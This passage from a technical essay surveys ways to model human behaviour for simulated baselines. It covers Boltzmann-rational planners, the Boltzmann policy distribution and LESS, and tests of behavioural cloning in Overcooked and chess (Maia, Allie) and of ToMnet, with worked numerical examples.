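The psychologist R. Duncan Luce laid the foundation in 1959 with an axiom about choice. It implies that every option has a positive desirability, and that people choose an option with a probability equal to its share of the total. The odds between two options therefore never depend on what else is on offer. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, taking the exponential of an option's reward as its desirability gives

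P(o) = exp(R(o)) / Σ exp(R(o′))

where the sum runs over all the options.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula from another direction. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behavior. Many probability distributions over paths can match the same records, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random one that still fits. When the options are whole trajectories, the formula becomes

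P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ))

Here τ is a trajectory, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, all trajectories are equally likely. As β grows, the predictions concentrate on the best one. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so β only has meaning relative to the units of the reward. The weight of an impact penalty is also written β, but the two are unrelated.

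A program can't list every trajectory, so it works backwards from the end. For each action in a state it computes Q(s, a), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σₐ exp(β · Q(s, a))

which is close to the value of the best action when β is large. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). These probabilities form a policy, so the planner can produce rollouts just as a clone can.

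### Predictions where there are no data

A designer could model the colleague with the plant by specifying a reward for keeping it alive and a penalty for walking. The planner would then predict what she does when there is a trolley in the corridor, a narrower trolley, or none, even if nobody had ever watched her.

The Overcooked clones' training data included no cooks with idle partners. A planner given the reward for soup would predict that in Cramped Room, where one person can do everything, the cook keeps working alone. Its prediction for Forced Coordination is less convincing. No action there earns a reward when the partner is idle, so the planner gives all six actions the same probability, and the simulated cook acts at random until the game ends.

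Rewards learned from people can work on a large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24 percent improvement in the quality of recommended routes worldwide. But that system learned from an enormous number of recorded trips, so this doesn't show that a planner can work without data.

### Three routes to work

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks to work and takes a slower route four days running. Suppose the main road takes 10 minutes, the way through the old town 12 and the canal path 15. If the reward is minus the number of minutes and β is 1, then relative to the main road's weight of 1, the old town has a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135, and the canal path exp(−5), or 0.007. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.142 gives probabilities of 88 percent for the main road, 12 percent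 for the old town and less than 1 percent for the canal path.

After the person has walked through the old town four times, the planner still gives a 12 percent chance that they will do so on the fifth morning. Its prediction depends only on the current state and the reward, and both are the same as on the first morning. In effect, the planner draws new random noise every morning to turn rewards into choices, so the earlier draws carry no information about the next one.

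Suppose instead that the person has one usual route, which they take 90 percent of the time, and takes each of the other two 5 percent of the time. We start with the planner's predictions as the probabilities that each route is the usual one, which are 12 percent for the old town and 88 percent and less than 1 percent for the others. After the person takes the old town route one morning, Bayes' rule multiplies its 0.12 by 0.9 and the other two probabilities by 0.05, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability that the old town is the usual route rises to 71 percent, and the probability that the person takes it the next day is 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.05, or 65 percent.

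| Mornings in the old town so far | Planner's prediction for the old town | Prediction with a stable habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 15% |
| 1 | 12% | 65% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 4 | 12% | 90% |

The planner can also predict each day correctly but get the weekly pattern wrong. Imagine a company where 12 percent of the staff always walk through the old town and the rest always take the main road. The planner correctly gives a randomly chosen employee a 12 percent chance of walking through the old town on any given day. But it predicts that over five days 47 percent of the staff will pass the old town's café at least once and almost none will pass it every day, when in fact the same 12 percent pass it every day. If an AI system closed that street, a baseline made this way would show a small loss for many people instead of a large loss for a few.

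Adjusting the coefficient β can't raise the probability of the old town above 34 percent, because the main road is faster and a rational person should prefer it. Adding a reward for being in the old town, worth four minutes to this person, raises it to 88 percent. But this treats a habit as a preference, and the two can lead to different behavior after a disruption. Somebody who loves the old town will go back when the street reopens, while somebody who had never tried the main road may not. Laidlaw and Dragan also note that a reward flexible enough to explain everything amounts to imitation learning and loses the advantage of needing little data.

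### Probabilities for whole policies

Their own solution keeps the exponential but applies it to policies instead of trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. In this model, called the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person in effect draws a policy once and sticks to it, so each action is evidence about later ones, including actions in other states.

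The commuter with a usual route is a simplified case. The full formula sums the rewards of all future days, so with a discount of 0.9 per day, a habit that wastes two minutes a day wastes about 20 minutes in total. At β = 1, the old-town habit would then start with a weight of about two in a billion relative to the main road, and four mornings would not be enough to overcome that. A coefficient that is sensible for single trips can therefore be far too large for policies.

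There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes two inputs, the state and a latent vector. The latent vector is a list of random numbers that stays fixed throughout an episode, and each vector makes the network follow a different policy. In a small test world, an agent carried apples from a tree to a basket around an obstacle, and the vector had two numbers. After training, one number controlled which side of the obstacle the agent took on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which side it took on the way back.

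The training rewards policies for doing the task well and for being diverse. A second network measures diversity by learning to tell the policies from random ones, and the policies lose reward when it succeeds. The random policies strongly favor one or a few actions in each state, which builds in the assumption that people are consistent. A version with less consistent policies predicted people less accurately.

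To predict actions during a game, the researchers sampled 50,000 policies and simulated one game with each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on these games to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far. This lets the model adapt to a player within minutes, although its training uses only the game's rules and reward.

For a baseline, we could treat the latent vector like the chance factors in a counterfactual, inferring it with the AI present and reusing it in the simulation without the AI. The colleague's habits would then carry over from the real morning to the simulated one. This only works if the habits don't depend on the AI.

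### The test in the kitchen

Laidlaw and Dragan tested four models on the games that pairs of people had played for the 2019 study, in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The models were a self-play agent, a standard Boltzmann-rational planner, the policy distribution and the clone, which had trained on a separate set of human games. At each step, each model predicted a person's next action.

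On all three layouts, the self-play agent and the standard planner were no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution came close to the clone's accuracy without training on any human games. Each layout also had a player who made the same poor choice whenever a certain situation came up. The policy distribution learned to predict this choice, while the standard planner kept predicting a better one.

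These results need a large qualification, which the paper gives in an appendix. Most of the recorded actions are "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting "stay". A three-minute game has about 1,200 steps, or six or seven per second, and people don't press keys that fast. One version of the new model, which ignored the reward and started from random policies, rivaled both the clone and the policy distribution, largely because it kept predicting "stay".

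When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these steps, the version without a reward did poorly. The standard planner improved but still did worse than the clone and the policy distribution. Those two had similar cross-entropy, and the clone was slightly more accurate. This comparison is the more convincing evidence for the new model, since it shows that knowing the reward helps to predict where people go when they move. The standard planner also looks better here than in the headline result.

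A baseline still has to include the waiting, because waiting determines how many soups a pair would have made. More randomness won't make the planner wait as people do, since the noise that makes a simulated cook pause also makes it drop onions and walk into walls. The researchers set the noise level, 1/β, at 0.1 because with any more noise the simulated cooks earned almost nothing.

The model also assumes that the reward is known and that people come close to maximizing it. Overcooked suits both assumptions, since everyone can see the score and the lowest-scoring pairs are missing from the data. The score is a much poorer guide to the behavior of players who seemed to be trying to break their AI partner. A designer would have to guess how much the colleague in the corridor cares about the plant, and an error in that guess would directly affect the penalty.

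A fixed policy also leaves out learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to choose the best option and is not a model of learning or exploration. Its alternative gives the person an estimate of the rewards that improves over time, so the total error over T choices grows more slowly than T. Such a commuter might start in the old town and gradually discover the main road. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, instead lets β vary from state to state, which could represent someone careful at crossings and careless elsewhere. But its prediction for a given state still wouldn't change after four mornings in the old town.

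### Starting from good play and adding a little data

A designer who has a few human games can combine planning and cloning. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained a self-play agent on a huge variety of small Overcooked kitchens, then used its network instead of random weights as the starting point for a clone. They reasoned that people's behavior is usually closer to an expert's than to random behavior, so scarce human data should go towards learning how people differ from experts.

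They tested this on a simulated human whose behavior they had fitted partly to real data. It played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and they trained the clones on half of those games. Unlike the earlier clones, these had no hand-made features to simplify the task. In five new kitchens, the clone that had started from random weights never delivered a soup, while the one that had started from the self-play agent scored much closer to the simulated human.

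The two clones had almost identical cross-entropy. The one without the head start had learned to put too much probability on waiting, which people do at about 55 percent of steps. This helps the average prediction but is useless in a rollout, where the players have to cook to produce any soup. So two models with the same score on single steps can produce very different baselines, one with plenty of soup and one with none. The test didn't involve new human games, and a realistic amount of soup doesn't prove that the simulated cooks make it the way people do.

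Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) came to a similar combination in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant to help people build houses in a more complicated world, a version of Minecraft with more than 20,000 possible actions at each step. The best human models for training it combined imitation with a search through future moves, so the simulated builder looks ahead but stays close to what a clone would do. The assistant reduced the number of actions that real participants needed. This result is good evidence that the human model is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts people who build alone.

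### Seventy ways through the old town

Luce's rule has another weakness, which economists have known about since 1960. Adding a duplicate of an option takes probability away from all the others. Suppose the old town is a four-by-four grid of blocks, which the person can cross from corner to corner by 70 equally short routes. If the map is detailed enough that the planner treats each route as a separate trajectory, the old town's total weight rises from 0.135 to 9.5 and its probability from 12 to 90 percent, even though the person and the travel time are unchanged.

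Bobu and colleagues tested the problem on people recruited online. One group chose between equally long paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5 percent went left. Another group of 37 people had the same choice plus two more paths on the right, very similar to the one already there. The standard formula predicted that the share going left would drop to 23 percent. The actual share was 41 percent, significantly higher than predicted.

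Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the number of similar trajectories:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s measures how similar trajectories ξ and ξ′ are, and the sum runs over all trajectories. If three paths on the right count as fully similar, each gets a third of its original weight, and the predicted share for the left stays at 47.5 percent. The old town would also go back to 12 percent.

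The data are consistent with LESS, but with 37 people the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 56 percent, so a partial correction would also fit. The designer also has to decide which routes count as similar. All the routes through the old town may be the same to a person in a hurry, but they will differ for someone who wants to stop at the café.

LESS and the policy distribution address separate problems. LESS corrects the prediction for the first morning, but it doesn't use the person's earlier choices to predict later ones. The policy distribution does, but its starting probabilities still depend on how many similar policies there are. This matters most early on, when the AI has few observations of the person.

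### When a wrong model still finds the right values

Much of the research on faulty human models aims instead to infer what people value. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm, for example to keep a mug of coffee away from a laptop. LESS usually gave more consistent estimates of what the person wanted from single demonstrations, but the standard formula was more consistent when all the demonstrations were pooled. These results concern the inferred reward, so they provide no evidence about what people would do next.

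Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the same question mathematically, asking when a method that assumes one model of behavior will infer a sufficiently accurate reward from a person who follows another. If the method assumes Boltzmann rationality but has the wrong coefficient, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. If the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the exponential formula. A method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error in that assumption.

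The result about the coefficient is reassuring for inferring values but not for prediction. If a designer supplies the travel times as the reward and uses β = 1 for a commuter whose true coefficient is 0.5, the planner gives the old town 12 percent instead of 25. It still ranks the routes correctly, but its penalty for travel time is too large. Habits can cause errors in both tasks. The result about optimal policies doesn't apply to someone who usually takes the slower route, because that person doesn't choose the best action most often.

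Skalse and Abate also proved that, for a broad class of models including this one, the inferred reward can be wrong if the method assumes the wrong discount or transition function. The wrong reward can still reproduce the observed behavior perfectly, but it can lead to errors when a baseline uses it to predict what people do in a changed environment.

Suppose a delivery robot blocks the espresso machine for ten minutes. A colleague can have instant coffee now, worth 5 to her, or wait for espresso, worth 10. Her discount factor is 0.9 per minute, which makes the delayed espresso worth 3.5 to her now. With β = 1, she waits for it 18 percent of the time. A designer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can fit the same 18 percent by concluding that espresso is worth only 3.9 to her. Both models fit her behavior with the robot there. Without the robot there is no delay, and she would choose espresso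 99 percent of the time. The designer's model predicts 24 percent, so it misses most of the robot's impact.

### Newer tests on people

Planners can do well in small tasks where researchers control the goal. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), participants could watch another agent and work out its goal before acting. A model that planned rationally and reasoned about the other agent's mind correlated at 0.83 with human behavior. The correlation between two halves of the participants was 0.80, so there was little left to explain at the group level. But people tended to watch for a step or two longer than the model did, and a correlation over a whole experiment can hide large errors about individuals.

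In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide a more demanding test, in which 52 people crossed a simulated road and 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their standard planner uses the exponential formula and looks ahead indefinitely, but has to learn the reward from the recordings. They also built a version with limited foresight, which contains several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. Another network sets each planner's weight in each state.

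Kim and colleagues kept some of the road maps and traffic scenarios out of the training data and tested the models on those. They tested predictions of single actions and also had the models complete rollouts, then compared the outcomes with what each participant had achieved. The outcome was whether a pedestrian reached the other side or a driver overtook every car.

| Task and model | Next-action accuracy | Cross-entropy | Average gap in success rate |
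|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians: clone | 69% | 0.95 | 19 points |
| Pedestrians: standard planner | 55% | 15.67 | 28 points |
| Pedestrians: limited foresight | 65% | 1.58 | 18 points |
| Drivers: clone | 79% | 0.62 | 14 points |
| Drivers: standard planner | 63% | 4.42 | 12 points |
| Drivers: limited foresight | 72% | 1.51 | 12 points |

The clone predicted single actions best in both tasks. The standard planner's cross-entropy was much worse than the 1.61 of a uniform guess over the five possible actions. It picked the right action more than half the time, but when it was wrong, it had often assigned nearly all the probability to the wrong action. Even the version with limited foresight, which had decent accuracy, was only slightly better than a uniform guess on cross-entropy.

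The rollouts gave a different ranking. The planner with limited foresight matched people's success rates slightly better than the clone did, and on the highway even the standard planner beat the clone. The differences are only one or two points, and the highway test had just four scenarios, but they suggest that a model with a goal can end up in roughly the right place after many wrong steps, while a clone can drift. The clone still did at least as well at matching how often people took each action. A penalty that depends only on whether people get across the road might therefore favor the planner, while one that depends on how they cross would favor the clone.

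## Chess: imitation learned from millions of games

Each Overcooked clone learned from a handful of games. Chess shows what behavioral cloning can do with far more data, because people played over a billion games online in 2019 alone and the sites recorded every move. A computer can also apply the rules of chess exactly, so if a simulated game looks wrong, the problem is in the model of the players.

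Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free chess site that gives every player a rating, which rises after wins and falls after losses. The average rating is about 1525. On the closely related Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent of the possible points.

### One network for each band of ratings

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with bands ranging from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Maia's design is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, but the researchers trained Maia to predict the move a person made instead of a winning move. Given the current position and each player's last six moves,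 each network assigns a probability to every legal move.

AlphaZero also searches possible continuations before it moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left this search out of Maia because even a little of it lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Including recent moves in the input raised accuracy by about 3 points.

They tested the networks on 10,000 other games from each band. They dropped the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. For comparison, they ran the same test on Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

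| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |

Each Maia best predicted players at or slightly above the level it had learned from, and its accuracy fell in both directions. Chess sites usually weaken Stockfish by limiting how far it looks ahead, but every limited version predicted strong players better than weak ones, instead of peaking at a particular level. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version gave the best predictions.

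Human chess mistakes are partly predictable, according to CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia. When someone makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for free, Maia's top prediction is that move more than a quarter of the time. Nobody could predict these mistakes if weak players were strong players who sometimes blundered at random. A Boltzmann-rational planner would predict them poorly, because it gives the worst moves the lowest probability, however tempting they look to a person.

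The nine networks are similar despite their different ratings. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65 percent of positions, and Maia 1900 predicts 46 percent of 1100-rated players' moves. Using a model of the wrong skill level therefore lowers accuracy by only about five percentage points.

Later models predict human moves more accurately. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several models on the same 884,049 positions. The Maia closest to each player's rating predicted 51.6 percent of moves correctly, and their own model, Maia-3, predicted 57.1 percent. GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model, reached 53.7 percent. Maia-3 receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one, which raised accuracy substantially, but extending the history to 31 brought no significant gain. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because, as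 CSSLab notes, the same person might play a different move on seeing a position again.

### Weak models that play too well

Errors compound over many moves, so a rollout is unlikely to reproduce a particular game. It can still produce games like those people play, and comparing playing strength is an easy way to check this.

Three of the nine Maias (Maia 1100, Maia 1500 and Maia 1900) play on Lichess as bots. Their pages on the site show their ratings in rapid games, in which each player has roughly 8 to 15 minutes.

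| Model | Players it learned from | Its own rating | Difference from the middle of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1513 | +363 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1662 | +112 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1751 | −199 |

The lowest and highest bands are 800 points apart, but the bots' ratings are only 238 points apart. In the faster blitz games, Maia 1100 was rated 1432 and Maia 1900 was later rated 1686 on Lichess, a gap of 254 points. A bot's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it, and the figures may come from different dates, but these factors probably don't account for differences of several hundred points.

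Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in their announcement, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, that every Maia plays above the level it learned from. The ratings support this for Maia 1100 and Maia 1500 but contradict it for Maia 1900. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) also judged Maia 1900 clearly weaker than the players it learned from, except in games so fast that people have almost no time to plan.

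The models seem to err in two separate ways. Strong players look ahead, which a network without search reproduces poorly, so the model of strong players is too weak. The model of weak players is too strong because it averages over many people.

### Five players who err in different places

Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Suppose five players face the same five positions, each of which has one sound move and one tempting mistake.

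| Position | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mistake | sound | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| 2 | sound | mistake | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| 3 | sound | sound | mistake | sound | sound | sound |
| 4 | sound | sound | sound | mistake | sound | sound |
| 5 | sound | sound | sound | sound | mistake | sound |

If five players face the same five positions and each makes a mistake in a different one, four of the five play the sound move in each position. A perfectly trained clone therefore gives that move a probability of 0.8 every time. If the clone always plays its top move, it makes no mistakes and plays better than anyone it learned from, so its rollout doesn't represent any of the five players.

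Always choosing the most common move removes only the mistakes that few people share. If three of the five players fell for a trap in a sixth position, the clone would fall for it every time.

If the clone samples from its probabilities instead, it makes one mistake in five positions on average, just as the players do, but its next-action accuracy is lower. The top move matches 20 of the 25 recorded moves, or 80 percent, while a sampled move matches with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. A designer who chose by accuracy would have the clone always play the top move, which gives the wrong number of mistakes. Programmers sometimes compromise by lowering the sampling temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, the chance of a mistake falls from 20 to 6 percent, so the clone still plays better than the people it is meant to imitate.

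Sampling gets the average number of mistakes right but doesn't reproduce any real player. Each person makes exactly one mistake, while a third of the sampled rollouts contain none and about a quarter contain two or more. If Ann sees the first position again, she will presumably fall for the same trap, but the clone samples a move again and may avoid it. This is the same problem as with the commuter who has a fixed route, and having millions of games doesn't solve it.

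In Overcooked, always choosing the top action trapped the clones in loops. In chess, the games look fine, so the error is harder to notice, but it could still distort a penalty. If the baseline uses only top actions, a person who knocks over a vase one time in ten never knocks it over in the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to interfere.

### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues dealt with the weakness of the strong models by adding search and penalizing it for departing from a human model. Let τ(a) be the probability that a clone gives to action a, and Q(a) the expected result after a. They look for the policy π that maximizes

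Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from τ, and λ sets the price of moving. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

If τ gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, the clone gives more probability to the actions people usually take, and the exponential shifts probability toward actions that look better when planning ahead.

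Suppose players choose a tempting mistake 60 percent of the time and a sound move 40 percent of the time, and win 50 percent of their games after the mistake and 70 percent after the sound move. With λ = 1, the probability of the sound move rises only from 40 to 45 percent. With λ = 0.2 it rises to 64 percent, and with λ = 0.05 to 97 percent. A move as good as the sound one that people play one time in a thousand stays below 0.3 percent at all three values, so the policy gets stronger but still rarely plays moves that people rarely play.

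They used this formula in Diplomacy, but in chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations one at a time and approximately solves a similar problem. A search setting controls how closely it follows the clone. With 50 simulated continuations per move, the best settings raised accuracy from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for Maia 1100, from 52.4 to 52.9 for Maia 1500 and from 53.2 to 54.3 for Maia 1900. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent.

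McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found the opposite, probably because their search followed the clone less closely. When Jacob and colleagues let their search depart further from the clone, accuracy dropped below that of the networks alone, to 47.4 percent for Maia 1100. The larger gain for Maia 1900 fits the idea that stronger players plan more.

Search had a much larger effect on whole games. Versions with search could predict people better than the plain models and still win more than 85 percent of their games against them, a lead of roughly 300 rating points. So a change of about one percentage point in next-action accuracy can accompany a very different level of play. The researchers didn't test these versions against people, so they had no direct evidence that the added strength was the right amount.

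Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time, and this version did not allow messages. With λ = 0.1, the new method predicted human orders as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than search without a human model and predicted human orders about 6 percent better. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29 and 38 percent of human orders, although one had started from a human model. Unlike in chess and Go, the new method did not clearly predict people better than plain imitation.

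### Rating as an input

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of numbers for each. These numbers change how the network processes the features of a position, so a designer can keep the position fixed and see how the prediction changes with skill. In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues, Maia-2's accuracy was 52.0 percent, barely above that of the separate networks. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, the current model can target any rating from 600 to 2600.

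*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a transformer trained on 91 million games. Allie learns one list of numbers for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and blends them for every rating in between instead of sorting players into categories. For a player rated 1500, for example, the blend is 60 percent of the 500 list and 40 percent of the 3000 list. Allie can therefore use what it learns from games at other ratings to imitate players at ratings with few recorded games.

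In an online test, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against four versions of Allie and the set of Maias. The researchers used the results to estimate the rating at which each system played.

| System | Estimated rating against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average gap to opponents' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, sampled moves | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
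| Allie, top move, always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

When Allie sampled its moves, it played at almost exactly the right strength against weak players. The version that always chose the top move was far too strong for them, but it was also set to imitate players rated 2500, so the table doesn't show how much of the extra strength came from choosing the top move. Against opponents rated 2500, the two versions had nearly the same rating setting, and the top-move version played 124 points better. This is roughly what we would expect from the averaging effect, though the two versions faced different people.

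Both were still far too weak for those opponents, and only search closed the gap. The adaptive version searches longer where it predicts a person would think longer. It used about as much computation as the fixed version but played 210 points better against the strongest group. The adaptive and fixed versions each predicted the next action with 55.9 percent accuracy, compared with 55.7 percent for Allie without search. Against weak players, search moved Allie further from the right strength, so a simulated baseline would need little or no search for beginners and a good deal for experts.

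Players also complained that Allie blundered late in games, although its accuracy at predicting human moves was highest in that phase. Zhang and colleagues caution that all the players knew they were facing a bot. Both observations could still be right, because accuracy is computed in positions that people reached, while the players saw Allie in positions it had helped create.

### Thinking time and giving up

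A rollout also has to predict how long people take and when they stop. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with the actual ones, but they tended to be too short. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to minimize the squared error in thinking time, which pushes predictions toward the average. If a player spends 2 seconds on nine moves out of ten and 40 seconds on the tenth, the average is 5.8 seconds, which the player never takes. A simulated player who always took the average time would also use the clock too evenly, and might never run short of time in a game where a real player would.

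*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) predicts how long a player will think before moving. Its model assigns a probability to each whole number of seconds from 0 to 120, with longer times counted as 120. It gives a separate distribution for every legal move, so it can predict that someone will recapture quickly but hesitate before a risky sacrifice in the same position.

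Maia and Maia-3 would also have trouble with players who are short of time, because their training data left out moves made in a player's last 30 seconds on the clock. Leaving those moves out makes sense for a clean test of chess skill, but a rollout of a whole game would have to include them.

Allie treats resignation as another possible move. It resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the person resigned, and in 0.1 percent of those where the person played on. The 0.1 percent error rate is small for a single prediction, but if the errors were independent, Allie would wrongly resign at some point in about 4 percent of games in which the person made 40 moves. A wrong resignation ends the game, so the moves that would have followed are lost.

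### From a rating band to one player

Modeling Ann instead of her rating band avoids the averaging. Monroe and colleagues recount that in 2021 researchers from the Maia project could reliably identify players from a few of their games, so even people with the same rating have lasting habits of their own. A year later, the researchers fine-tuned models on single players, continuing the training on only that player's games, and this improved the predictions of the player's moves.

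In the five-player example, fine-tuning on Ann's games should raise the probability of her mistake in the first position and lower the probability of the other four players' mistakes. If the change is large enough, even a rollout that always picks the most probable move will include Ann's mistake and none of the others. Real positions rarely repeat, though, so the model has to learn what kinds of traps she falls for.

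Most people have left far fewer records than keen chess players. To model a player, a later system, Maia4All, starts with the model of a similar prototype player and adjusts it. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia4All needs only about 20 games. *Matilda* starts from Maia-3's predictions for a given rating and learns how a particular player departs from them. It is designed to keep playing style separate from strength, and works with players rated above 2500.

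Modeling style separately from rating could help with a baseline that covers months. Suppose an AI tutor has coached Ann for half a year, and the designer wants to know how she would be playing without it. Her style might carry over from her old games, but her rating would probably have changed anyway. A model that takes rating as an input can simulate her at 1300 or 1400, but the designer still has to predict which rating she would have reached on her own. Records of players who had no tutor are a natural source for that prediction.

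## ToMnet: a network that learns to model other agents

A theory-of-mind network trains once, on many individuals, and can then adjust its predictions to a new one after seeing a few episodes of their behavior. Fine-tuning a chess model to one player, by contrast, takes extra training for every new player. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known theory-of-mind network, ToMnet, in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They distinguish a general theory of mind (the prior, in Bayesian terms), which is stored in the network's weights, from an agent-specific one (the posterior), which the network infers from a particular agent's past behavior.

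### One prediction in three parts

ToMnet models artificial agents that move through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze contains four colored objects, and the episode ends when the agent consumes one by walking onto it. In the harder mazes, the agent also gets a reward for reaching a star before consuming an object. ToMnet receives the whole maze and the agent's moves as input, but not the agent's reward or policy.

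Suppose that in each of four earlier mazes, an agent went to the star and then to the blue object. In the current maze, it has walked past the blue object and just reached the star.

1. The character network turns each of the four earlier episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total can encode that this agent prefers blue.
2. The mental-state network processes the current episode so far, along with the character summary. Its output can encode that the agent has seen the blue object, and where.
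3. The prediction network combines both outputs with the current map. It should give a high probability to a step back towards the blue object, and to blue being the object the agent consumes.

The prediction network also estimates how much of its future time the agent will spend on each square, separately for discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which correspond to looking roughly 2, 10 and 100 steps ahead. This output is useful for a baseline because it predicts where somebody will be without a rollout, so single-step errors can't compound. But it doesn't give the order of visits, and it depends on the surroundings behaving as they did in training. Every maze held only one agent, so ToMnet learned nothing about how an agent responds to a robot.

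### From random agents to trained ones

In the first experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities for its five actions (four moves and staying put), wherever it was. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how lopsided they are. If an agent has taken the same action on all n occasions so far, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will do so again as

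(α + n) / (5α + n)

With α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one favorite action, and observing an action once raises the probability that the agent will repeat it from 20 to 96 percent. With α = 3, one observation raises it only to 25 percent, and five observations of the same action raise it to 40. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities for the population it trained on, and its predictions were worse for a different population. A network trained on people with fixed habits would be far too confident about an impulsive person after watching her for one morning.

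The second experiment used agents that planned the best route to a favorite object and lost 0.01 points per move. After observing one earlier episode, ToMnet made predictions that qualitatively matched what the agents did. Even with no earlier episodes it did better than chance, because any of these agents would leave a corner or take the only object within reach. The researchers then raised the penalty to 0.5 points per move for a fifth of the agents, so these agents usually went for the closest object. If an agent had made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the maze. If an agent had taken a green object that was the closest one, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something nearby.

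In the third experiment, the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One kind was blind but had a memory, another saw the 5-by-5 area around it but had no memory, and the last had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others.

| Parts of ToMnet in use | Loss for next action | Loss for objects consumed | Loss for future squares |
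|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, but character summaries shuffled among agents | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

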